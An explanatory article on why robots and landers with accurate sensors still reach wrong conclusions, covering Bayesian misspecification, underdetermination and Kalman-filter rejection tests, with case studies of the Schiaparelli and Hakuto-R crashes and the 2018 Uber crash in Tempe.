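# Why robots that sense better than people still reach wrong conclusions, and how such errors can be detected

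## Why better measurements do not guarantee better conclusions

A robot acts on conclusions that its software draws from measurements. *Sensing* obtains the measurements, such as distances, images or accelerations. *Inference* uses them to draw conclusions about what is there, what will happen or what the robot should do. The two can fail separately. For example, a driverless car may measure a pedestrian's position to within a few centimetres and still predict the wrong path for her. Roboticists mostly encounter this kind of failure as a bug, while statisticians study it as model misspecification and philosophers of science as underdetermination.

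Better sensors reduce the random part of a robot's error, and they can reduce other parts if they happen to measure the right thing. But they cannot correct a false assumption about what the measurements mean. Many robots do fail because they sense badly, and better sensors fix those failures.

### What machine sensors do better than people

Schoettle (2017), in *Sensor Fusion*, compared human drivers with the three main sensors on automated vehicles: cameras, radar (which uses radio waves) and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The typical figures at the time were these:

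| | Horizontal field of view | Range | Finest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human eyes | about 120° with both eyes | at least 1,000 m by day, 75 m at night under low beams | 0.02° |
| Radar | 15° to 90° | 250 m | 0.5° to 5° |
| Lidar | up to 360° | 200 m | 0.1° |
| Camera | 45° to 90° | 100 to 150 m | varies |

Machines outperform people most clearly in the dark, because radar and lidar supply their own illumination. A ring of sensors also covers every direction at once and does not tire. Sensor ranges have grown since 2017. The robotaxi company Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars on its sixth-generation system, with overlapping coverage up to 500 metres away. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026), an account of the sensors on its driverless trucks, reports a lidar range of more than 450 metres. At 65 miles an hour, a truck takes about 15 seconds to cover 450 metres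 and under three seconds to cover the 75 metres that low beams light up for a driver.

The eye's only advantage in Schoettle's figures was finer detail. It could resolve an angle of 0.02°, or about 3.5 centimetres at 100 metres, while the lidar of 2017 resolved 17 centimetres and radar nearly 90 at best. Heavy rain, fog and snow shorten the range of eyes, cameras and lidar, and none of them can detect anything through a building.

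Schoettle also judged people better at reasoning and at recognising ambiguous patterns. That judgement is now partly out of date. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 general-purpose AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18, misreadings of an image accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, including 31% that misjudged a position, direction or path and 23% that were miscounts. The models received every image uncropped, so these errors arose after the information had reached them. Extra computation did little to prevent them. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score for consistent answers fell by 42 points in mathematics but only 3 in vision. The results show that a model can misread a complete image,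 but they don't measure how often robots err, because these models do not drive cars and the researchers picked questions that some model had already failed.

### From measurement to decision

Most driving software turns measurements into actions in stages. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software for vehicles, describes a one-way sequence of modules. *Detection* picks out a cluster of laser returns or pixels as an object. *Classification* labels the object. *Tracking* links detections from successive moments into the history of one object, and *prediction* extends that history into the future. A planner then makes the *decision* about where to drive. Some newer systems train a single network to do all of this, which makes the stages harder to see, but the network must still solve the same problems.

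An error can enter at any stage. During measurement, a highly reflective road sign can distort a lidar's picture of its surroundings, a fault that Waymo redesigned its lidar to avoid (Waymo, 2026). During detection, software may treat a pedestrian and the van beside her as one object. During classification, a sofa that fell off a truck may fit none of the available labels.

Tracking software must match each detection in the current frame to the same object in the previous one. If two cyclists pass each other and the software swaps them, it assigns each the other's speed and direction. *Defeasible Reasoning*, by the philosopher John Pollock, argues that anyone who re-identifies objects must assume that they mostly keep their properties from one moment to the next. If a chair and a desk could trade shapes, colours and places while nobody was looking, an observer would misidentify both. Observation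 cannot establish that assumption, because checking it already requires re-identifying objects.

Tracking errors carry over into prediction. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) explains that prediction takes an object's speed and lane position from its tracked history and uses them to forecast its future positions. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, a car detected a pedestrian but did not predict that she would cross, after its software had repeatedly changed her label and discarded her tracked history each time. Prediction can also fail when labelling and tracking are correct, for instance when a cyclist turns without warning.

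A robot can make a wrong decision even when the information it relies on is correct. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2025) tested four systems that combine prediction with planning, replacing their forecasts with the movements that other road users would really make. On 80 difficult simulated scenarios, all four scored lower with the perfect forecasts. The best of them, DTPP, fell from 37 to 25 on a scale of 100. In one intersection scene, DTPP hit a pedestrian when it had her true path but missed her when it used its own inaccurate forecast. Forecasts still helped on a larger and easier set of scenarios, where removing them altogether lowered every planner's score. The researchers attributed much of the problem to the candidate paths from which a planner chooses, since even perfect forecasts cannot help it choose a path that is not among them. In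 a scene that called for several lane changes, the learned planners proposed none. A rule-based planner scored 64 on the difficult set when its candidates included neighbouring lanes, and 43 when it had the same number of candidates but none in neighbouring lanes.

Errors also grow as they pass from one module to the next. According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), existing modular systems have no practical way to prevent this in real time. The modules typically exchange only a few numbers per object, such as position, velocity and acceleration, so a later stage cannot check them against the original image. Aurora gives the example of its trucks, where a slight shift in the estimated position of a distant object may change the side on which the truck passes it. Passing on the uncertainty of each label along with the label helps somewhat. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based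 Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs in simulation and found that the one that forwarded its uncertainty handled complex scenes better.

### Averaging removes noise and leaves bias

A rangefinder measuring a true distance d can illustrate how much additional readings help. Each reading equals d + b + e, where b is a fixed bias and e is noise that is independent between readings, with mean zero and standard deviation s.

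The average of n readings misses d by b plus the average noise. Squaring that error gives b², plus a cross term of 2b times the average noise, plus the square of the average noise. The cross term has an expected value of zero. The average of n independent noise terms has a variance of s²/n. So the root-mean-square error is

√(b² + s²/n)

With noise of 10 centimetres and a bias of 3, the formula gives:

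| Readings (n) | Actual error, √(b² + s²/n) | Error estimated from scatter, s/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 cm | 10 cm |
| 10 | 4.4 cm | 3.2 cm |
| 100 | 3.2 cm | 1 cm |
| 10,000 | 3.0 cm | 0.1 cm |

The right-hand column shows what an engineer would calculate from the readings alone. After 10,000 readings, the estimate is still 3 centimetres off, with an error bar of one millimetre. The extra readings improved the estimate but made the error bar thirty times too small. A quieter sensor has the same effect, since it only lowers s. The readings alone cannot reveal b. Detecting it requires measuring a known distance or using another instrument with a different bias. Noise shared by all the readings, such as noise from a vibrating mount, also behaves like bias, because the s²/n term assumes that the readings' errors are independent.

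### Confidence among wrong hypotheses

Leaving out the true explanation usually does harm, even though an error of three centimetres often doesn't. Many robots weigh explanations by Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data (its *posterior*) is proportional to its probability beforehand (its *prior*) times the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true (its *likelihood*). The software computes this product for every hypothesis it can consider, together called the *hypothesis space*, and divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to 100%.

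Suppose a car's software can label an obstacle as a vehicle, a cyclist or a traffic cone, and the obstacle is an overturned sofa. The three labels have equal priors, and their likelihoods are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001. The priors cancel and the likelihoods add up to 0.031:

- vehicle: 0.02 / 0.031 ≈ 65%
- cyclist: 0.01 / 0.031 ≈ 32%
- traffic cone: 0.001 / 0.031 ≈ 3%

Even the leading hypothesis, "vehicle", gave the data only a one-in-fifty chance, although the result looks like a fairly confident judgement with one serious rival. Adding a fourth label, "loose furniture", with the same prior as the others and a likelihood of 0.5, gives that label a posterior probability of 94% and reduces "vehicle" to 4%.

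Dividing by the sum removes the information about how well the hypotheses fit overall. Multiplying all three likelihoods by ten would leave the posteriors unchanged, even though every hypothesis would fit ten times better. Posteriors only show how each hypothesis compares with the others on the list. The sum measures absolute fit, so a program that monitors it can detect when every hypothesis fits poorly.

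A low likelihood has to be judged against a baseline, because any detailed observation is improbable under every hypothesis, including the true one. Even when a photograph shows a van, its exact pixels are very unlikely. The likelihood of an observation under "vehicle" should therefore be compared with the likelihoods that actual vehicles produce under the same hypothesis. If those are usually near 0.4, a value of 0.02 suggests that "vehicle" is wrong, though how low the value must be to trigger an alarm is a separate problem.

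More data makes the error worse by making the car more confident that the sofa is a vehicle. Suppose the car takes five independent looks at the sofa and gets the same likelihoods each time. "Vehicle" is then favored over "cyclist" by 2⁵, or 32 to 1, and its posterior rises to 97%. After ten looks, it is 99.9%.

A *misspecified model* is one whose hypothesis space lacks the truth or whose assumptions about the data are false. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior of such a model confines itself to a particular set of hypotheses, the "asymptotic carrier", as data accumulates. This set depends on the model, on what the prior allows and on how the world generates the data. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved a related result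 for much richer models, whose posteriors gather near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an observation and the probability that the hypothesis gives it, averaged over the observations the world actually produces. The model therefore settles on the least wrong hypotheses available to it. In the rangefinder example, software that assumes zero bias will converge, with growing certainty, on a distance 3 centimetres off.

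Berk also found that when a model excludes the truth and several of its hypotheses tie for closest to it, the posterior may never settle on one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only two possibilities, heads 70% of the time or heads 30% of the time, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. An ordinary run of 55 heads and 45 tails therefore produces odds of (7/3)¹⁰, about 4,800 to 1, in favour of 70%, while 45 heads and 55 tails would produce the same odds in favour of 30%. As the tosses continue, the posterior swings between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) later gave conditions under which a posterior does converge on a single point, without assuming that the model is right.

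These theorems assume that a model's conclusions do not affect the data it receives, but a robot's conclusions affect what it measures next. A car that mistakes the sofa for a slow vehicle and stays back never gets the close view that might correct the mistake. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) reviews how the theory extends to such cases, which economists have studied in people and firms.

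### Several explanations, one set of data

A robot can also reach a wrong conclusion when the true explanation is among those it considers, because the data can fit other explanations too. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper can't have bought six oranges, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Finding out which would take different information, such as an itemised receipt, rather than a more precise total.

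The encyclopedia distinguishes this problem, in which several theories fit the same evidence, from one that the physicist Pierre Duhem described. A prediction always rests on several assumptions, so its failure does not show which one is wrong. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and attributed the discrepancy to an unseen planet, which led them to find Neptune. They later tried to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan does not exist and the error was in Newton's theory. Engineers face a similar choice when a robot's forecast fails, since the error could lie in the sensor, the map, the label or the assumed pattern of motion.

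Philosophers disagree about how far underdetermination reaches. John Stuart Mill thought that besides any two rival hypotheses there were probably a thousand others that nobody had the experience to think of. *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (Norton, 2003) dismisses the general thesis, that all evidence necessarily underdetermines any theory, as little more than speculation built on a poor account of induction. Robots can reach wrong conclusions even if the general thesis is false. A self-driving car must act on the evidence of the last second or two, and two explanations may fit that evidence equally well even if another ten seconds of evidence would rule one out.

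### Two kinds of evidence against a conclusion

Pollock supplied the vocabulary for detecting such errors. Most everyday reasoning is *defeasible*, meaning that further information may force one to withdraw a conclusion that the reasoning justified. *Rebutting* evidence is a reason to think the conclusion false. If someone has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white, a black swan is rebutting evidence. *Undercutting* evidence weakens the link between the reasons and the conclusion but leaves open whether the conclusion is true. If a wall looks grey and the light turns out to be dim, the wall may well be grey, but its appearance is no longer much of a reason to think so.

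Pollock applied the distinction to artificial agents in *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World* and quantified it. If perception is right with probability p in the present circumstances, it gives a reason of strength 2(p − 0.5). An agent whose colour vision is right 95% of the time has a reason of strength 0.9 to believe that a red-looking object is red. If the agent wears rose-coloured glasses, so that only 60% of red-looking objects are red, the strength falls to 0.2, and at 50% it is zero. Undercutting evidence can therefore weaken a conclusion by degrees. Aurora describes a similar adjustment in its trucks, which give radar more weight when dust obscures the cameras.

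A second instrument that reads 3 centimetres shorter than the rangefinder is rebutting evidence, and a note that nobody has calibrated the rangefinder since its last repair is undercutting evidence. The poor absolute fit in the sofa example is mainly undercutting evidence, because it removes the reason to trust the 65% without suggesting a better label.

Rebutting evidence requires another source of information about the same fact, but undercutting evidence requires only knowledge of the conditions in which the original source goes wrong. A monitoring program can therefore have undercutting evidence without access to the truth. Sources can also cancel each other out. Pollock imagines two equally reliable people who come into a windowless room, one reporting rain and the other none, and concludes that the listener should form no belief about the weather. A self-driving truck on a motorway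 can also leave such a conflict unresolved, but it cannot simply stop, so the closest equivalent to withholding judgment is often to slow down.

### The case for richer sensors

Many people who build driverless vehicles would say that enough good sensing removes most of these errors. Waymo says a basic lesson of its nearly 200 million driverless miles is that safe AI "requires equally resilient inputs". The argument is stronger than it looks from the bias formula, because richer sensing usually means adding different instruments, not just taking more readings from the same one.

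Different instruments tend to have different biases. If three rangefinders have independent biases of around 3 centimetres, each as likely to make a reading too long as too short, their average has a typical bias of 3/√3, or about 1.7 centimetres. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes software that exploits this independence by letting cameras, lidars and radars detect other cars separately before it combines the results, and reports that the method worked on real data from difficult situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin made a similar argument about science, that a new instrument may distinguish between theories that no present observation can separate.

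A new sensor can also measure what software previously had to infer. Aurora's lidar measures an object's speed directly from the Doppler shift of the returning light. A truck with such a lidar depends less on matching objects across frames to estimate speed, so tracking errors affect its estimates less.

Both arguments have limits. Biases are not always independent, since fog degrades cameras and lidar together, and a single faulty label can lead a robot to misinterpret data from all its sensors. Waymo and Aurora are describing their own products, and neither account gives error rates.

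More sensing does not by itself supply a missing hypothesis. Aurora's engineers evidently agree, because they built a separate program for this problem, called the Remainder Explainer. It takes the sensor returns that the main software could not classify and estimates whether they come from a physical obstacle. It then scores how important it is to avoid the obstacle, based on size, likely material and movement. Aurora reports that near El Paso the program detected a charred trailer that partly blocked the lane, an object unlike any in its training, and the truck drove around it. In terms of the sofa example, the engineers added a catch-all label to the list. The label needs dense, accurate measurements to work, so richer sensors deserve part of the credit. But it covers only whether something solid is there and worth avoiding, which is enough for a stationary object like the trailer.

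Better sensors therefore lead to better conclusions when the robot has considered all the competing explanations and these predict different readings that an affordable sensor can detect in time. Problems caused by noise or darkness meet these conditions, as do most questions about where solid objects are, but questions about people's intentions often do not. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb for a car to pass and one about to step out may stand in the same place, in much the same posture, and produce the same measurements to the centimetre. The robot can then tell them apart only when one steps off the kerb. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, she reaches a car's path two metres away in about 1.4 seconds, while a car at 30 miles an hour covers 19 metres.

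## Two landers that misjudged their own altitude

Altitude is one of the simplest things a robot has to infer, because it is a single number and doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Two landers still misjudged it by several kilometres while their altimeters were working. Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, crashed on Mars in October 2016. Hakuto-R Mission 1, a lander from the Japanese company ispace, crashed on the Moon in April 2023.

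A descending lander usually has two sources of information about its altitude. The first is an inertial measurement unit, which contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure how fast the craft rotates. Software adds up the rotation rates to get the craft's orientation, or *attitude*, and adds up the accelerations to get its velocity and position. Small errors accumulate in these sums, so nearer the ground the lander uses the second source, a radar or laser that measures the distance to the surface directly.

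### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, reconstructed the Mars descent almost second by second for ESA's inquiry board. The parachute opened at 14:45:23 UTC, at about twice the speed of sound, and the module began to swing about two and a half times a second. One swing was faster than a gyroscope could measure, so the instrument set a flag to show that it had saturated. Its limit was about 187.5° a second, according to Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018), in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction*.

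While the flag was set, the navigation software assumed that the module was turning at exactly the limiting rate. Aboudan and colleagues found that the saturation lasted one second, so the software counted 187.5° of rotation in one direction. The module was actually swinging back and forth, so most of its rotation cancelled out. The software's attitude estimate ended up about 165° wrong, as if the lander were hanging nearly upside down, and it stayed wrong after the swinging died away soon afterward.

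The radar came on at 14:46:19 and worked properly. It measured distance along the module's own axis, so the software had to correct for tilt:

altitude = measured range × cos(angle from vertical)

At 14:46:38 the radar's central beam measured a range of 4,764 metres. The module was about 5° from vertical, so its true altitude was about 4,750 metres. If the software took the angle to be 165°, it would have calculated an altitude of about −4,600 metres from the same range, because the cosine of 165° is −0.966.

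The software checked the radar against the inertial estimate, and the check failed for more than five seconds. The designers had programmed the software to use the radar anyway in that case, because landing was impossible without it. Any of several assumptions could have caused the failure, which is Duhem's problem, and the designers had not considered that the estimated attitude might be wrong.

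At 14:46:49 the lander released its parachute and back shell because its estimated altitude was below the limit for release. The thrusters started two seconds later. They were set to switch off when the lander's estimated energy from height and speed fell below a threshold. In Martian gravity, an altitude of −4,600 metres contributes about −17,000 joules per kilogram, while a descent at 79 metres a second contributes about 3,100. The estimate therefore met the condition at once, and the thrusters shut down after three seconds, the shortest time the control logic allowed. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned burn as 30 seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground some 34 seconds later at about 150 metres a second. It had already switched on its surface instruments before impact.

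### Limits on what is physically possible

The simplest check that could have caught this error is a *plausibility limit*, which compares a value with what physics or the mission plan allows and needs no second sensor. The inquiry board recommended several such limits. For instance, altitude cannot be negative, and it cannot drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. The board also pointed out that the radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the module had been pointing at the sky.

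The saturation flag was available even earlier, more than 80 seconds before the parachute release. It was evidence that the gyroscope's reading was unreliable.

To recover, the lander would have needed to detect the error and work out its attitude another way. The board thought the radar could have made the second step possible. The radar had four beams, and over flat ground the differences in their lengths show how far the craft is tilted. Aboudan and colleagues later did this calculation with data from 14:46:28, 21 seconds before the lander dropped its parachute, and got a tilt of about 20° and an altitude of 5,544 metres. Their work shows that the radar data was sufficient for the calculation, but it doesn't show that flight software could have done it reliably in the time available.

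The engineers did not plan for saturation because it looked unlikely in their simulations. Their Monte Carlo analysis, which simulates many descents with randomly varied conditions, had produced rotation rates above 150° a second, and they judged the remaining margin sufficient. But their model left out how a parachute's area pulsates when it opens at supersonic speed. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory later ran simulations with a more detailed parachute model, the rotation rate exceeded the gyroscope's limit in many of them.

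The engineers also believed that the saturation flag would last 15 milliseconds. At 187.5° a second, that is less than 3° of rotation. Nobody had measured the real duration when the instrument arrived, or tested how it behaved when saturated. The board concluded that with a 15-millisecond flag, the landing would probably have succeeded and the other weaknesses would probably never have come to light. One of those weaknesses stemmed from a shortage of funds, which had led the project to give up its duplicate electronics. Schedule pressure then encouraged shortcuts in planning for faults.

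### Hakuto-R's rejected altimeter

ispace's lander had a more elaborate defence against bad measurements, and that defence caused the crash. According to the company's own analysis, ispace (2023), the craft began its descent from about 100 kilometres and followed the plan until the scheduled landing time. Early on, the altitude from the inertial unit agreed with the laser rangefinder, as company executives told SpaceNews. Then the lander crossed the rim of Atlas crater, where the ground drops by about 3 kilometres. The measured altitude rose sharply, as it should have.

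The software had a filter that rejected any altitude reading too far from its own estimate. The engineers had added it to protect the lander from a broken sensor. The filter classified the jump as a sensor fault and excluded the laser's readings from then on. Without them, the estimate reached zero while the lander was still about 5 kilometres up.

According to ispace's analysis, the lander was descending at less than 1 metre a second, though some accounts describe it as hovering until its fuel ran out. At that speed, the last 5 kilometres would have taken more than 80 minutes. The fuel ran out long before then, and the lander fell. SpaceNews gives the impact speed as more than 100 metres a second, which is consistent with a 5-kilometre free fall in lunar gravity (about 127 metres a second from rest).

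The crater rim accounts for about 3 of the 5 kilometres of error. Neither ispace's analysis nor the SpaceNews report explains the rest. Part of it may have accumulated after the software began rejecting the laser's readings, since an inertial estimate drifts when nothing corrects it.

The engineers had tested the filter mostly against different terrain. ispace had planned to land in Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, but changed the site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that the company settled on Atlas only a month before the December 2022 launch. ispace acknowledged that its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain along the new route. Draper, an American engineering company, supplied the software, but ispace took responsibility because it had set the requirements.

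### How an innovation test rejects the truth

ispace has described its filter only in general terms. The standard version of such a check is the *innovation test* in a Kalman filter, a method that keeps a running estimate together with a figure for its uncertainty. For a single quantity such as altitude, each cycle goes as follows:

1. The filter predicts the altitude, x, and the variance of its prediction error, P.
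2. The sensor supplies a reading, z, with noise variance R.
3. The filter computes the *innovation*, z − x, which is the difference between the reading and the prediction.
4. If the innovation is larger than k√(P + R), the filter rejects the reading and keeps its prediction.
5. Otherwise it moves the estimate towards the reading by a fraction P/(P + R) of the innovation, and reduces its variance.

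The square root in step 4 is the standard deviation the innovation should have if the prediction and the sensor both behave as modelled. In that case, with k = 3 and normally distributed errors, the test rejects about one good reading in 370.

Suppose a filter predicts an altitude of 5,000 metres with a standard deviation of 50 metres, and its laser has a standard deviation of 20 metres. The innovation's standard deviation is √(50² + 20²), or about 54 metres, so the test rejects any reading more than 162 metres from the prediction. The lander then crosses a crater rim and the ground drops by 3,000 metres. The true altitude is now 8,000 metres, and the laser reads 8,010. The innovation is 3,010 metres, or 56 standard deviations, so the filter rejects a nearly correct reading and keeps a prediction that is 3,000 metres too low.

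An electronic fault that added 3,000 metres to the laser's output would produce the same innovation, the difference between the measured and predicted altitude. The test measures this difference and attributes it to the sensor.

Rejecting one reading also makes the filter more likely to reject the next, because the estimate stays wrong and the next reading is just as far from it. The filter's uncertainty grows while it receives no corrections, which gradually widens the range of readings it will accept. But if that growth comes only from an uncertainty of 1 metre a second in vertical speed, the range takes about 17 minutes to widen enough to include the true reading. Software that stops using a sensor altogether after a failed test, as ispace's apparently did, loses even this slow means of recovery.

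The test would have worked if the filter's uncertainty had properly accounted for the terrain. With a standard deviation of 1,500 metres instead of 50, the acceptance range grows to about 4,500 metres and the estimate moves almost all the way to the laser's reading. But a faulty reading 4 kilometres off would also pass, and the estimate would shift towards it. A better solution is to widen the range only where a map shows a cliff, or to include the height of the ground in the prediction.

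A delayed measurement can cause the same kind of rejection on a smaller scale. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns that a filter can reject an accurate reading that arrives late when the vehicle is moving fast. Schiaparelli was moving at 79 metres a second under its parachute, so a reading half a second old would be off by about 40 metres.

Innovation tests are still worth using despite these failures. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) reports that the agency has used extended Kalman filters, a version for nonlinear problems, on more than a hundred Space Shuttle flights and many other missions without ever attributing a failure to one. It recommends keeping the filter's stated uncertainty accurate, partly because the filter uses it to reject unsuitable readings. It also recommends a command that overrides the rejection test, and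 a backup trajectory that measurements never alter, from which the filter can restart.

*Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), the handbook behind the bulletin, has a foreword by the engineer Robert Bishop. He warns that engineers sometimes use a filter without first studying its uncertainty figures, and so trust its estimates too much.

An override that depends on people on Earth is of limited use. A radio signal takes only a little over a second to reach the Moon, so controllers might have had time to intervene in ispace's landing if they had recognised the problem. A signal to or from Mars takes at least three minutes each way, and Schiaparelli's whole descent was meant to last less than six, so controllers could not have responded in time.

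### Two landers that suspected the wrong part

| | Schiaparelli | Hakuto-R Mission 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Working altimeter | Radar | Laser |
| What was wrong | Attitude estimate, by about 165° | Altitude estimate, eventually by about 5 km |
| Result of the check | Radar and inertial estimate disagreed | Laser and estimate disagreed |
| Response | Combined the radar with the bad attitude | Excluded the laser |
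| Height at start of free fall | About 3.7 km | About 5 km |

Both landers' checks detected a real disagreement, and both design teams had assumed that the altimeter would be at fault. Schiaparelli's software nevertheless accepted a bad value, while Hakuto-R's rejected a good one. ESA's engineers thought it was better to keep using the radar altimeter when its readings were in doubt than to have none, but ispace's preferred to continue without the laser altimeter in that situation.

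If the landers had swapped rules, Hakuto-R might well have survived, because it was upright and the laser readings forced back in after five seconds would have been accurate. Excluding the radar would probably not have saved Schiaparelli, because its inertial estimates of position and velocity were wrong too.

A plausibility limit also has to apply to the right quantity. The inquiry board's proposed limit on sudden changes in altitude would have caught Schiaparelli's error, but a similar limit would have rejected Hakuto-R's true reading. A lander's height above the ground can jump by 3 kilometres when it crosses a cliff, so the limit should apply to its distance from the centre of the Moon, which can't jump. Hakuto-R's designers could also have limited the time allowed between the altitude estimate reaching zero and touchdown. A lander at zero altitude and still descending must touch the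 ground almost immediately, so every further second without contact was evidence against the estimate.

### Measuring how much sensors disagree

If two sensors that measure the same quantity disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which sensor is at fault. A third sensor allows a majority vote, provided that the sensors do not share a fault. Many robots have neither duplicate sensors nor a reliable prediction to check readings against, so they must look for contradictions in the data they have.

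Carlson and Murphy (2012), in *Use of Dempster-Shafer Conflict Metric to Detect Interpretation Inconsistency*, tested this on a robot that mapped indoor hallways. Its map was a grid, and each reading divided its support for a cell among "occupied", "empty" and "unknown". To measure the conflict between two readings, they multiplied the support the readings gave to incompatible answers, added up the products to get a number k, and calculated log(1/(1 − k)).

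If one reading gives a cell 0.8 for "occupied" and another gives it 0.7 for "empty", with the remainder unknown in each case, k is 0.56 and the conflict is 0.82, using natural logarithms. The conflict is zero when the readings are compatible and rises without limit as k approaches 1. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, it measures how serious the contradiction is, and a program can add it up over many readings.

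The robot made five runs in each of three hallways with a ring of 16 sonars and a laser scanner. Smooth walls deflected the sonar, and large windows in one hallway let the laser through. Both sensors worked to specification, so the errors came from how the software interpreted their readings. The researchers analysed the sonar and laser data separately, which gave 30 experiments, and compared each resulting map with one they had drawn by hand.

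The best of their 11 indicators counted how often a single reading sharply increased the conflict in a cell already mapped as probably occupied or empty. It raised no false alarms and missed 7% of the cases in which sensing was poor. Its score correlated with the actual error in the map at up to 0.77. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers tried 355 combinations of indicator and threshold on the same 15 runs, and the hallways were uncluttered.

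Reducing conflict also doesn't necessarily reduce error. Carlson and Murphy describe an earlier project in which Yi and colleagues (2000) used conflict to adjust a robot's sonar model. The resulting map was more consistent but not accurate. A more sensitive measure of conflict would have helped Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R little, because their software had already detected a large conflict but had no way to find its cause.

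### When the sensor itself failed

ispace lost a second lander, Resilience, on 6 June 2025. This time the laser rangefinder was at fault. ispace (2025) found that valid measurements arrived too late for the lander to slow down, and ruled out the guidance software and the propulsion system as causes. The company found no sign that it had installed the rangefinder at the wrong angle or that the craft had tilted abnormally. It concluded that the instrument had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected.

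Sookdeo (2025) reports in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder* that the laser gave no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile up. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that the last data came from 193 metres, when the craft was moving at 42 metres a second. If it was moving straight down, stopping before the surface would have required a net deceleration of about 4.6 metres per second squared, nearly three times lunar gravity.

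A better rangefinder could have prevented this crash, but not the one in 2023, when the rangefinder's readings were correct. The Mission 1 filter could not have helped Resilience, because it could only reject readings and Resilience was missing them. Company officials said at a press conference that their software fixes after Mission 1 had worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025). But the flight was a weak test of how the new software would handle a real jump in altitude, because the software had no laser readings to accept or reject for much of the descent.

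An external task force later looked beyond the rangefinder to the rest of the system. ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) lists the task force's seven recommendations, which include more testing, better fault detection and *terrain-relative navigation*, in which a lander works out its position by matching images of the ground to a map. ispace says it will install such a system, which would give future landers a position estimate that does not depend on the rangefinder. Terrain-relative navigation could also have helped Mission 1 by showing that the lander was crossing the rim of Atlas when the laser reading jumped.

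## Tempe, 2018: a car that detected a pedestrian and did not predict that she would cross

Unlike a lander, a self-driving car has to predict what people will do. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

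The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its system reported no sensor failures during the trip. Street lights lit the road. The car was driving itself in the right-hand lane at about 45 miles an hour, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk, walking from the median, on the car's left, towards the right-hand side of the road.

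### Changing labels, changing forecasts

Uber's software sorted objects into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other", which meant unknown. It then forecast each object's path partly from its label. Before the crash it produced these results:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
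| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Static and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The first label came from the radar and the rest from the lidar, and none of them was "pedestrian". At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer past Herzberg on the right, which was the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and it registered an emergency for the first time. Judging by its recorded speeds, the car was then about 22 metres from the point of impact. It hit her at 39 miles an hour.

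### No hypothesis for crossing mid-block

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study for the investigation, the software made its forecasts by giving most objects a goal that depended on their label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. Crossing mid-block was missing from the software's list of goals, much as "loose furniture" was missing from the list of labels in the sofa example.

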